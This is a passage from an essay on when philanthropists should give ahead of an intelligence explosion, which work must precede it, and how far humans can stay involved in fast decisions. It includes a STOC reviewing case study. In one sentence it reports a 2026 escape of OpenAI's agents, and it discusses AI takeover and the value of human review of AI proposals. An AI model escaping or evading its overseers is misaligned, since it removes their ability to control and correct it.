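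It can also affect a large cause if donors all follow the same few recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Monthly Roundup #45*, reports that Coefficient Giving and the foundation Good Ventures are raising their annual spending on charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, as a one-off surge before the new donors arrive. Mowshowitz thinks the surge is probably better than holding the money but worries that growing so fast will create bad incentives.

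A donor's share of funding is a reasonable measure of influence in a contest where one side's spending cancels out another's, such as an auction or an election, but a poor one when a task has a fixed cost. A vaccine works just as well however rich the other donors are, and falling prices make it cheaper to develop later. A donor who waits to fund a task like this risks that another donor may pay for it first, or that it may come too late.

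Manifund also thinks MacAskill underestimates how much a donor could usefully spend now. Its main example is American politics. It expected $20 billion to be spent on the 2026 election alone, and it wanted wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion. The sum is evidence that politics can absorb a lot of money, but with so much already being spent, another million might change very little.

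### What 5% and 50% imply

In the basic model in Trammell's work on patient philanthropy, spending *x* in a period does *h* × *u*(*x*) of good, where *h* is how influential the period is. The donor should move money between periods until an extra dollar does the same expected good in each.

Suppose *u* is the logarithm, so that every doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Let the donor give *x* now and hold *K*, which grows to *GK*. An extra dollar does *h*₁/*x* of good now. An extra dollar held does *p* × *h*₂ × *G*/(*GK*), which simplifies to *p* × *h*₂/*K*. Setting the two equal gives

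*K*/*x* = *p* × *h*₂/*h*₁

The growth factor *G* cancels out because higher returns make each held dollar grow more but also make the donor richer later, when an extra dollar does proportionally less good. If *u* is the square root instead, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as the donor gets richer, so growth does matter: *K*/*x* = *G* × (*p* × *h*₂/*h*₁)².

For each recommendation, the table shows the value of *p* × *h*₂/*h*₁ that would justify it, calculated from these formulas. This value is how influential the fast period would have to be compared with the present, after allowing for the chance of losing the money.

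| Share given before the end of 2029 | Logarithm, any growth | Square root, tenfold growth | Square root, hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 1.4 times | 0.4 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 0.5 times | 0.15 times |
| 50% | 1 time | 0.3 times | 0.1 times |

Giving only 5% before 2030 requires the fast period to be 19 times as influential as the present if returns are logarithmic, which is a bold claim, but only 1.4 times with square-root returns and tenfold growth. Two donors who agree about AI shares and the importance of the fast period could therefore still reach very different answers if they disagree about how quickly good projects run out. The calculation also assumes a single donor, and crowding by others would raise every figure in the table.

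### Whether the money would still matter

In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible on making it go well. By the time investments pay off, people may be dead or may have lost control. If things are going well, he expects funding to be plentiful and the best opportunities to be gone. He doesn't object to hedging or to saving for personal use.

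This is the problem of linked averages again, since returns are highest in the futures where Mowshowitz thinks money does the least good. But he leaves little room for a time when investments have grown and important decisions are still open. Suppose that by such a time a held dollar has grown to ten, each of which does half as much good as a dollar given now. Holding would then do five times as much good as giving now. If held money does no good in any other future, holding is better when the chance of such a time is above 20%. The chance may well be higher if humans keep control of AI, because people are unlikely to settle questions like votes for digital minds and the ownership of other star systems as soon as AI becomes superhuman.

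Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI makes the danger come sooner. The objection applies most clearly to someone who puts new money into an AI company. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no money directly, but heavy demand pushes up the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly because of their views on extinction risk. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so making the best ones more likely is worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has less reason to give quickly, and may see more clearly how to help once the explosion has begun. For a donor who cares mainly about preventing extinction, money left over after the explosion is of little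 use, whether or not humanity survives.

That explains much of MacAskill's disagreement with Mowshowitz but less of his disagreement with Manifund, because Manifund's crowding argument applies even to a donor who does not fear extinction.

People also disagree about what money will buy after AGI, even if all goes well. Reich points out that fewer causes might need philanthropy in a world of abundance, so donors who believe their own predictions should give sooner. Cook, who has modelled the timing of spending on AI safety, guesses that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence and that donors should give more aggressively now.

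There is also a good argument that money will matter more. Today most people have influence because others need their work. If AI can do nearly all of that work, people without capital would lose that influence, while people with capital could turn it directly into research, lobbying or construction. Even if most goods were abundant, people would still compete for energy, land and places in orbit, and there would be prices as long as many owners traded with each other. This argument assumes that property rights survive. Money would mean little if a single AI system or government planned the whole economy.

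### Keeping the money and its purpose

Even if money in general keeps its value, a particular fund may not. A government could tax it heavily or seize it in an emergency. The risk rises with the fund's size, since a foundation that owned a large part of the world's wealth would be an obvious target. In a discussion of his 2019 essay, MacAskill thought a small fund's chance of losing its value, including through a change of purpose, was below 2% a year. At 2% a year, the fund would have about a 90% chance of lasting five years.

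Evidence about people's commitments is less encouraging. Value drift is a change in the aims of the people who control the money. Very limited data on two groups of altruists imply that 11% of one and 18% of the other drifted away each year over five years, which would leave 56% and 37% still committed. A *p* of one-half is therefore not especially pessimistic for a donor who relies on their future self. Some drift may be an improvement, for example when successors understand better than the founder how to do good.

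MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors could bind themselves by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. This protects the money if the donor becomes selfish, but the foundation's own aims may drift. According to Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, foundations often end up with aims that differ from their founders'. Precise instructions can also become outdated. Benjamin Franklin, for example, left money to lend to apprentices who wanted to start businesses, which made sense in his day. If a century of change takes a decade, a charter written in 2026 could be equally out of date by the late 2030s.

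Donors can also set money aside for charity and never give it away. Reich worries that newly rich AI employees will put their money into donor-advised funds, which give donors the full tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for paying the money out. Berger is less concerned because these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich answers that some accounts may still sit untouched for a lifetime. Holding money for a particular period makes sense only if the donor has also decided how to tell when it has begun.

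### Learning how to give

MacAskill's main worry about waiting is that people may need years of practice to spend large sums well. AI can write grant proposals quickly, but a donor may still need to watch real projects succeed or fail, one after another. Manifund argues that giving now provides this practice and starts organisations that can use much larger sums later. New organisations have to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and both take calendar time.

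Suppose that the good done is proportional to the money spent, and that a donor gives away a share *s* now purely to learn, with no direct benefit. For this to be worthwhile, the lessons have to make the remaining money more effective by more than *s*/(1 − *s*). If the donor gives 5% now, the threshold is 5.3%, which seems easy to achieve. It rises to 43% for giving 30%, and to 100% for giving half. Learning is therefore a strong reason to give something now, but it hardly justifies giving half unless those grants also do a lot of good directly.

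Manifund replies that the two kinds of spending are hard to separate, because a grant that does good today usually also teaches the donor something and builds up the organisation. It also finds MacAskill's plan to leave much of the later work to aligned AI uncomfortably close to letting AI take over. A donor could avoid the most extreme version of this by having AI find and check projects and people choose among them, though the choosing might then be slow.

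### Why small donors differ

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $10 billion who can find only $300 million of excellent projects a year can put just 3% of the money to good use in that year, while someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project on the list. In the holding rule, *m* is therefore high for the billionaire, whose last dollar does little good today, and much lower for the small donor.

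The difference shrinks if small donors give to projects that a billionaire would otherwise fund, since the billionaire then keeps more money and the small donor has in effect chosen to hold. It's greatest where a big donor can't easily replace small ones. For example, American law caps what one person may give to a candidate for Congress, and a small donor may know a promising researcher whom no foundation has heard of.

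In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Jeff Kaufman describes acting on a view like this. He and his wife Julia had been giving away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81%, because they thought there was limited time to stop powerful AI from being disastrous. They also hoped that money spent now would help set up organisations that could use the larger donations to come. Kaufman expects that they will use up all their savings except those for retirement. This is close to Mowshowitz's advice, with an exception for personal security.

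### Spending towards an uncertain date

The figures for 2029 assume that donors know roughly when the fast period will begin. Michael Dickens, who has written extensively about when philanthropists should give, built a model for donors who know neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research it will take to make it safe. Once a decade, they decide how much of their capital to spend on safety research and invest the rest. If they have funded enough research when AGI arrives, their utility is the logarithm of their remaining capital. If they haven't, everyone dies and the capital is worthless.

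If there is a 50% chance of AGI by about 2050, the best plan is for the donors to start spending a few decades beforehand, peaking at about 3% of capital a year. If there is a 50% chance within a decade, it is better to spend 5% a year during that decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the chance doesn't reach 50% for a century, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years.

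From August 2026 to the end of 2029, MacAskill's 5% works out to about 1.5% of the budget a year, and Manifund's 30–50% to 10–18%. Dickens's shortest timeline gives a rate between the two, but that rate depends heavily on the assumption that money left over after AGI will still do some good. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and the best plan spent far more of the capital each decade, in some conditions all of it.

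Dickens's model is too coarse for a fast period that might last only a few years, because it assumes that donors act once a decade and that money turns into research instantly. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a model Cook helped build, funders learn from a "fire alarm" that AGI is near and can then spend everything they have left. Research money can do more good after the alarm than before it, which is a reason to hold some back.

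This works only if funders recognise the alarm while there is still time to act. In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz calls the 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents "our clearest fire alarm yet". A donor who agreed with him could accept Cook's model and still start spending everything today.

### Moving money between decisions a year apart

Suppose the fast period has begun, and people will settle the command of automated armies this January and the ownership of the asteroids next January. At 5% a year, $1 saved between the two decisions would become only $1.05. But if the economy doubled every month and returns kept pace, $1 would become $4,096. Savings growing at 5% a year would take about 170 years to grow that much, which is most of the patient longtermist's two centuries. If the economy doubled every two years instead, $1 would become only $1.41.

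Some investors' returns might not keep pace with the economy. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth 61 cents if interest rates are 5% a year, but about a tenth of a cent if rates rise to 100%. Long-term bonds held for the fast period could therefore lose almost all their value as it began. Shares in today's leading companies would be safer only if those companies stayed ahead, and six months of monthly doublings would give new rivals many chances to overtake them. Even a 4,096-fold gain would not buy a larger share of the asteroids at an auction if every other bidder's wealth had grown by the same factor.

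Holding money for the later decision can be worthwhile even without high returns. In the logarithmic version of Trammell's model, a donor who cares equally about both decisions and doesn't expect to lose the money should keep half of it for the second, whether the economy doubles every month or hardly grows. The donor still needs to act in time, and a foundation whose board meets every three months could miss a decision that arises and passes within one month unless it has already set the money aside and approved the grant.

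So the fourth premise is mostly false for money. It would be true if the January decision left the donor's money worthless or in someone else's hands, but that would be causal collapse, which could also happen if the decisions were fifty years apart. The premise is more plausible for preparation that money can't buy quickly.

### The choice that disappears

A fund set up today for use in 2226 would have to last through any fast period that began in the next few decades. Its trustees would face the decisions about constitutions, digital minds and space long before the planned date, and to keep saving they would have to believe that a still more influential time lay ahead. That might be true if, for example, one country led by so much that it could put off settling space for thousands of years. But after a fast period had produced centuries' worth of discoveries, the trustees could no longer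 count on their successors knowing much more than they did, which was one of the main reasons for waiting.

Holding money for centuries therefore makes little sense for someone who is confident that the fast period is near. MacAskill puts the chance that it starts in the next ten years at over one in three, which leaves a substantial chance that it starts later or never. A donor who takes those slower possibilities seriously could still keep some money for the more distant future. They wouldn't have to commit it to 2226 now, since they can keep holding it if the fast period doesn't arrive.

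Donors still have to choose between giving before the fast period and giving during it. For a donor with $10 billion, the difference between giving 5% and 50% by the end of 2029 is $4.5 billion in grants. A donor who cares about AI safety has good reason to give more early, nearer Manifund's end of the range, because new money is likely to crowd into that field and because grants to prevent a takeover can't help once one has happened. If the same donor cares about who gets the asteroids, much of the best spending may have to wait until there are negotiators to advise and proposals to test.

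## Work that must come before the fast period, and work that can wait

A donor can save money and spend it in a day when an opportunity appears, but negotiating a treaty, electing a government or teaching diplomats about digital minds takes longer. Anyone who wants to influence the later decisive moments therefore has to choose which work to start now and which to leave to later people or AI systems.

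### The case for working only on alignment

Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only task that needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. They would consider early work on space law, for example, wasted in either case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for this all-or-nothing view.

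The risk of takeover is a weak reason to postpone other work. If the risk is 20%, work on space law loses only a fifth of its expected value. The case for waiting therefore depends on the claim that an aligned superintelligence would solve everything else, but people use "aligned" in two ways. In a discussion of his essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), Michael Dickens distinguishes an AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it from one that does what people want. He thinks almost everyone in the field is working on the second kind. Such an AI would solve the problems its owners cared about, which might not include the rights of the digital minds whose labour made them rich. Even if an AI found the right answer to an ethical question, people might not act on it. Dickens points out that factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers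 condemn it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that deferral is often sensible, but they describe several situations in which it fails.

### When the problem arrives before the help

Work can be left for later AI to help with only if that help arrives before the decision has to be made. AI may be able to distort public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it. A coup would be harder to repair, because people who seized a country with the help of intermediate AI would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

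Safety research may have the same problem. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most AI capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most safety research. This is only a forecast, but companies do spend far more on making models capable than on making them safe.

People can delay a decision or get AI help with it sooner. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send probes beyond the Solar System for now, without settling who owns the stars. To get help sooner, researchers could collect specialist data for training useful models, or write down well-defined questions for AI to work on. Governments could change their own rules on using AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public.

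*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives an idea of how much such preparation could help. If all goes well, AI might make safety researchers' work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. They would then do 13 years' work in two, but Greenblatt thinks delays in adopting the systems and other difficulties might waste half of the benefit, leaving about six extra years of work. By the same arithmetic, preparation that halved the waste would add about three more.

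The order in which AI abilities arrive also matters. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* argues that early changes affect who has power and what tools exist when later ones come. For example, governments might agree on limits if AI could verify treaties before it could run an army, but if AI could run an army first, there might be nobody left to negotiate with by the time it could verify treaties.

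### Precedents and slow procedures

Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large a drone army each country builds later. Decisions about asteroid mining could similarly set precedents for other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements that take effect only if a specified condition is met, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the size of Earth's. They also think a new treaty could require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Governments might accept that easily now because none is planning such a mission.

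But a rule that people accept before they have any reason to break it may not last once they do. The Outer Space Treaty has survived for nearly 60 years, but nobody could have made much money by breaking it in that time. Early rules are probably more dependable when they stop a powerful interest from forming. In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, one contributor suggests banning a technology that AI could use to intensify factory farming. The ban would be much easier to pass before farms relied on the technology. The same contributor suggests making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. Such controls achieve only a little now, because most would-be attackers don't know how to use the ingredients, but if AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients will become the main obstacle.

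Official procedures also take time that AI can't easily save. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech coronavirus vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the delay was partly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved ten times as fast, 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

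Elections are slower still. The next American president takes office in January 2029 and serves until January 2033. If the fast period falls within that term, voters will have chosen the person in charge by November 2028, and the parties will have narrowed the choice months earlier. Company heads often stay for about as long, and replacing one can take months or years. Better AI during the fast period could improve these leaders' plans, but it would come too late to help choose different leaders.

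People also need time to learn. Humans who stay in charge will rely partly on what they already know, and a minister who first hears about digital minds during the fast period may not catch up. Today, AI researchers can refuse to work for a company that behaves recklessly, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they organise to do so together. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs. If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues, this could be one of the first opportunities to be lost.

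### A bargain that needs an uncertain winner

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. Philosophers call this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything.

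This is true if each additional unit of resources is worth less than the one before. If value rises with the square root of resources, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. Economists often write this kind of preference as

*u*(*x*) = (*x*^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

where *x* is resources and γ measures how quickly extra resources lose value. (At γ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm.) American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume that γ is 1.4 for people's own wealth.

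Suppose the winner ends up with 1,000 times what each country has now, and the loser keeps only what it has. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the prize that a country would accept instead of racing.

| How extra resources lose value | Country with a 20% chance of winning | Country with an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (γ = 0) | 20% | 80% |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 5% | 65% |
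| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 0.4% | 25% |
| American guideline (γ = 1.4) | 0.2% | 3% |

In the square-root case the two countries need only 70% of the prize between them to prefer a deal, so they can bargain over the other 30%. If extra resources never lose value, a deal gains them nothing, and the effort of negotiating would be enough to prevent one. A movement that wanted to fill as many star systems as possible with its own kind of society might have preferences like this. So might a ruler who cared only about being supreme, since nobody can share supremacy. The guideline figure describes how people value their own income, and governments may well want extra power more than people want extra income.

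Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If both countries think they have an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 65% in the square-root case, and both demands can't be met. With logarithmic preferences, each would settle for 25%, so they could still agree.

As the winner becomes clearer, a deal becomes harder to reach. At a 99% chance of winning, the leader in the square-root case would want a 98% share. In Forethought's note on short timelines, MacAskill guesses that the United States has a 95% chance of beating China if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 80% if that happens by 2035, and 50% if it happens by 2045. So if superintelligence comes soon, the two countries may already know too much about who would win to agree on anything like an equal split. A bargain within a country may be easier. Almost all Americans might now support a rule against any small group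 taking over the government, because few of them expect to be in that group.

Even an attractive bargain fails if nobody can enforce it, because a winner with superintelligence would have no selfish reason to share. The countries would need a mechanism that the winner could not switch off, and a way to check that it worked. AI might help them design one, but they would have to trust the mechanism before either side had won. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were scrapping nuclear bombers, and eventually someone thought of sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord argues that people find solutions like this only after thinking about a problem for a long time.

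### Work that AI will overtake

In other cases an early start gains very little. If 100 researchers spend three years searching for new drugs by hand, they do 300 researcher-years of work. If AI then supplies the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, it could repeat that work in 11 days. The early search helps patients who get a drug in the meantime, but it makes almost no difference after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for tools that reshape human preferences, though they would still want a few people to become experts because these technologies could affect other decisions.

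Whether work can wait depends on how long it will take with AI's help and how long before the decision that help arrives. If useful AI arrives two years before a decision, a huge review of the legal literature can wait, since AI could finish it in days. A treaty that takes 16 months to negotiate even with AI's help would only just fit, and one that takes three years would have to start earlier. If the decision came 40 years after the AI, all of this work could wait.

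Compression leaves less time for every kind of work, but AI speeds up only some kinds. An early start therefore becomes more valuable for treaties, elections and training, and less valuable for research that AI will soon do in bulk.

Compression also changes some older advice. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that people can't see distant threats clearly, so early work on them may address the wrong problem. He thought it plausible that specific research done at the time would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Improving the direction of the effort, acquiring skills or recruiting people early could be worth ten times as much as doing so later. He also allowed that some research has to start early because its many steps must happen in sequence.

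When Ord wrote this, surveyed experts typically expected human-level AI in 2040 or 2050. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes 95 times as large in 25 years but only 1.7 times as large in three, so a short wait removes most of the benefit of recruiting first and acting later. A short wait doesn't remove the problem of nearsightedness, because three years in which technology advances ten times as fast as normal may be as hard to predict as 30 ordinary years.

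*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), by Vladimir Nesov, argues that even a very incomplete research agenda gives future AIs doing research something to work on, so people needn't rely entirely on the AI's judgement about what to study. The agenda will help only if those in charge of the AI take it seriously, and writing it takes time away from making today's systems safer. The argument supports spending six months writing down a clear problem more than it supports spending ten years trying to solve it.

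Dickens is more pessimistic about research into the problems that would remain after alignment, such as AI welfare and moral error. He doesn't expect meaningful progress within ten years, since comparable problems in philosophy have seen little progress in 300 years. He thinks the best response is to pause AI development until people know how to solve these problems, though he doubts that a pause is achievable. His pessimism is persuasive for the nature of consciousness, but people can often agree to leave a question open without knowing the answer.

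### Which parts of the three decisions can wait

Governments might automate their armies before they have a superintelligence to consult, so people need to decide beforehand which orders the machines should refuse, and choose responsible leaders to command them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want democratic countries to share the data centres and the supply chain for advanced chips, so that no single country controls them. That work has to start early too, because chip factories take years to build. The details of a world constitution can wait, as long as nobody gains the power to impose one in the meantime.

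Most research into consciousness in digital minds can wait until AI can help with it. Basic protections should come before the results, because industries might already depend on unprotected digital labour by then. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is to find out which rights would be desirable, and when. Dickens's doubts apply to the most philosophical parts of that research. How to count copies of a digital mind in an election is a more practical problem, and political scientists could make progress on it now.

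Engineers can leave the design of star probes to AI, but a temporary ban on launching them can't safely wait until someone has a launcher, because its owner would then have a reason to refuse. Countries could put off some of the rules for mining the Solar System by making an agreement that takes effect when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year, it would match the present size of Earth's in under seven years. Negotiators could fill in the details during that time, but they would already need a treaty that bound the leading countries.

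### When nobody knows the date

Planning would be much easier if people knew when the fast period would begin. Forethought's note compares how much good the same effort would do if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover do the most good if automation is two to ten years away. Experts who can start immediately have the most influence at the short end of that range, because there would be no time to train others. Funders have more influence at the long end, when organisations have had time to grow and donors may be able to hire AI workers.

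MacAskill and his co-author also estimated the chance that a future without AI takeover would avoid other serious failures, such as extreme concentration of power, and turn out close to the best possible. MacAskill put it at 4.4% if automation comes in 2027, 6.8% if it comes in 2035 and 4.3% if it comes in 2045. His co-author put it at 21%, 27% and 14%. By both sets of estimates, a future without takeover is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case, unless a person could reduce the risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 case. They say they might have ranked 2027 first on a different day, so the figures are a poor basis for choosing a career.

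For work on the later hinges, they tentatively favour planning for 2045. A takeover would be less likely by then, so improvements to the future would be more likely to matter, and people would have had longer to work out what to do. Some projects also need that long. A candidate who wins a state office in 2028 might be influential nationally by 2045, but probably not by 2030. These estimates of how much good the work would do assume that each date is correct, so anyone using them still has to multiply them by the probability of that date.

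In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. Writing a book, in his example, might take five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, Ord guesses that this risk leaves it the best option about half the time.

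Ord also points out that a later transition would happen in a different world. By 2035 there could be different leading AI companies, a new American president and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. People preparing for that world should rely less on personal contacts at today's companies and more on skills they can use anywhere.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. METR has since published its findings about Anthropic, and other people now expect transformative AI much sooner. But even a large change in the odds may not rule out slow projects. A five-year project that would do three times as much good as a quick one is still the better choice if it has more than a one in three chance of finishing in time.

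A project has to be finished before the decision it is meant to influence, which may come after AI has arrived. If countries divide up the asteroids 30 years after transformative AI arrives, a five-year programme to train space negotiators can wait until the AI exists. If they do it after two years, the programme has to start at least three years before the AI arrives, when nobody can be sure of the date. Some negotiators will probably finish training many years before they are needed, but starting the programme later to avoid this would risk having none ready when the talks begin.

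## Whether unaided humans would still take part

People could spend years preparing to negotiate over asteroids or digital minds, and then find that AI systems were doing the negotiating. People might still sign the result, but whether they had really taken part would depend on how much they understood when they signed and whether they could have refused.

### Five degrees of human involvement

People can decide unaided, meaning without advice, analysis or drafting by AI. They can also decide with AI advice, approve or reject proposals that AI has written, or set goals in advance and leave AI to pursue them. Or they can have no role.

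| Degree of involvement | What it would mean for a treaty on asteroid mining | Do people call it "in the loop"? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding unaided | Delegates study the subject, write the text and vote on it without AI | Rarely, because the phrase implies a machine |
| Deciding with AI advice | Delegates question AI analysts, then choose the terms themselves | Yes |
| Approving AI proposals | AI systems negotiate a text, and ministers accept or reject it | Yes |
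| Setting goals in advance | Governments tell AI systems to share out mining sites fairly and never see the individual decisions | Sometimes, if a person can step in |
| Having no role | AI systems share out the sites by standards of their own | No |

A government that promises to keep humans "in the loop" promises very little about how much those humans will understand. In common use, the phrase means that the machine can't act until a person agrees. That covers both a delegate who argues with AI advisers for a month and a minister who has ten minutes to sign a text that nobody in the ministry has read. Military planners say "on the loop" for someone who watches a machine and can stop it, but in ordinary speech people often use the two phrases interchangeably.

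The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will be able to follow finance, politics or science any more. People could still hold every formal power of approval then, but a minister who signs everything and couldn't say what would make them refuse has almost no role.

### Why people do not speed up with technology

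An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute, so a draft treaty of 100,000 words takes almost seven hours to read. If AI systems wrote a thousand rival drafts in an afternoon, one person would need more than three working years to read them. AI could summarise the drafts, but then the reader would depend on the summaries.

Reading is also the easy part for delegates, who still have to win each other's trust, consult people at home and sleep. Legislatures learn largely by passing a law, watching what happens and amending it, and that cycle can take five years however fast technology moves.

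In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what this mismatch could do by imagining the last century at ten times the speed. If the speed-up starts in 1925, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens late that year, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War starts and ends within seven months. From then on there is more than one nuclear close call a year.

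In the compressed history, the Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The captain of a Soviet submarine wrongly believes that war has broken out, and Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on board, has less than an hour to talk him out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

In the real crisis, Kennedy took six days to get from the first photographs of the missiles to announcing a naval blockade, and several of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. At ten times the speed, he would have had about 14 hours. Robert Kennedy said that a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier choice. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits how the advisers' opinions changed that week. AI could have analysed the options much faster, but it could have done less to help Khrushchev, who needed time to find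 a way of backing down without humiliation.

### Room for ten decisions, and a hundred arriving

Suppose a national security council faces ten major decisions a year, the most it can handle, and spends about 36 days on each. If decisions start arriving ten times as fast, an unaided council will face 100 a year and leave 90 unhandled.

AI help that tripled the council's capacity would still leave 70 decisions unhandled each year. If the council took decisions in order, one that joined the queue at the end of the first year would wait more than two years, during which technology would advance by more than 20 years' worth. The council could instead hear all 100 and spend less than four days on each. Even with three times as much work done per day, each decision would then get less than a third of the care it used to get.

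More capable AI might not help. Suppose 24 of the original 36 days go to research and drafting, and the other 12 to meetings, persuasion and votes. If AI does all the research and drafting instantly, the council can make three times as many decisions, but further improvements in the AI don't raise that limit. To handle 100 decisions a year, the council's members would have to cut their own 12 days to fewer than four, or let AI do some of the deciding.

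The council could divide the work among ten committees, but many of these decisions affect each other. If one committee gave votes to digital minds, it would change the electorate that would ratify another committee's constitution.

An unaided council could also pick out the decisions that matter most. Suppose the second-biggest decision matters half as much as the biggest, the third a third as much, and so on. The top ten of 100 would then account for 56% of the total importance, and the top 30 for 77%, so even an unaided council could keep more than half of what mattered in human hands. But somebody has to rank all 100 first, and if AI does that, it largely sets the agenda. Some of the lower-ranked questions would also be settled before the council got to them. If nobody has decided whether companies may build armed robots, for example, some company may go ahead and build them.

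### Theoretical computer science as a live case

Researchers in theoretical computer science already face a queue of this kind. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the field's leading conferences, and a committee of 99 researchers chooses its papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cared. The committee fears a flood of mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

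STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences and considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027. In November 2026, its public list showed 1,665. If three committee members had to read each paper, the number each member had to read would have grown from about 24 to 50, though outside reviewers do some of the reading.

The committee responded with rules it calls experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. STOC's call for papers also requires every listed author to be human. Authors, committee members and reviewers may all use AI. Reviewers must say how they used it, and the committee expects them to evaluate the work themselves, using AI only to support their judgement.

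Each submission also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and show that they understand the result. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. So an author can use AI to find a proof, as long as they can explain it.

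Even this test adds to the queue. Videos for all 1,665 papers would run 555 to 833 hours. One person watching 40 hours a week would need 14 to 21 weeks, but authors learn the results only 11 weeks after the video deadline. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch the videos.

Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. According to STOC, submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits most authors to 20 papers and allows only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. These limits are a sensible way to ration attention, but they favour insiders. A parliament that rationed its time in the same way would find it hard to hear from groups that had never had a voice, which could include digital minds.

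STOC's reviewers won't announce their choices until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the rules work. But a group of experts, facing only a doubling of its workload, gave up on unaided work almost immediately and tried to preserve human understanding and responsibility. Governments would find it harder to preserve these, because a conference can limit submissions and reject a paper with little harm to anyone, while a government can't limit how many urgent decisions its rivals force on it.

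### What a human check is worth

Having people approve AI proposals makes sense only if they catch enough of the bad ones. Suppose 5% of an AI's proposals are bad, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of those but also wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 100 proposals, the reviewer stops three bad ones and nine or ten good ones. The review is worthwhile only if letting a bad proposal through does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If the reviewer is short of time and catches only 30% of the bad ones, the figure rises to 6.3.

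| How much worse a wrong approval must be than a wrong rejection | 5% of proposals are bad | 0.5% of proposals are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, who catches 60% | 3.2 times | 33 times |
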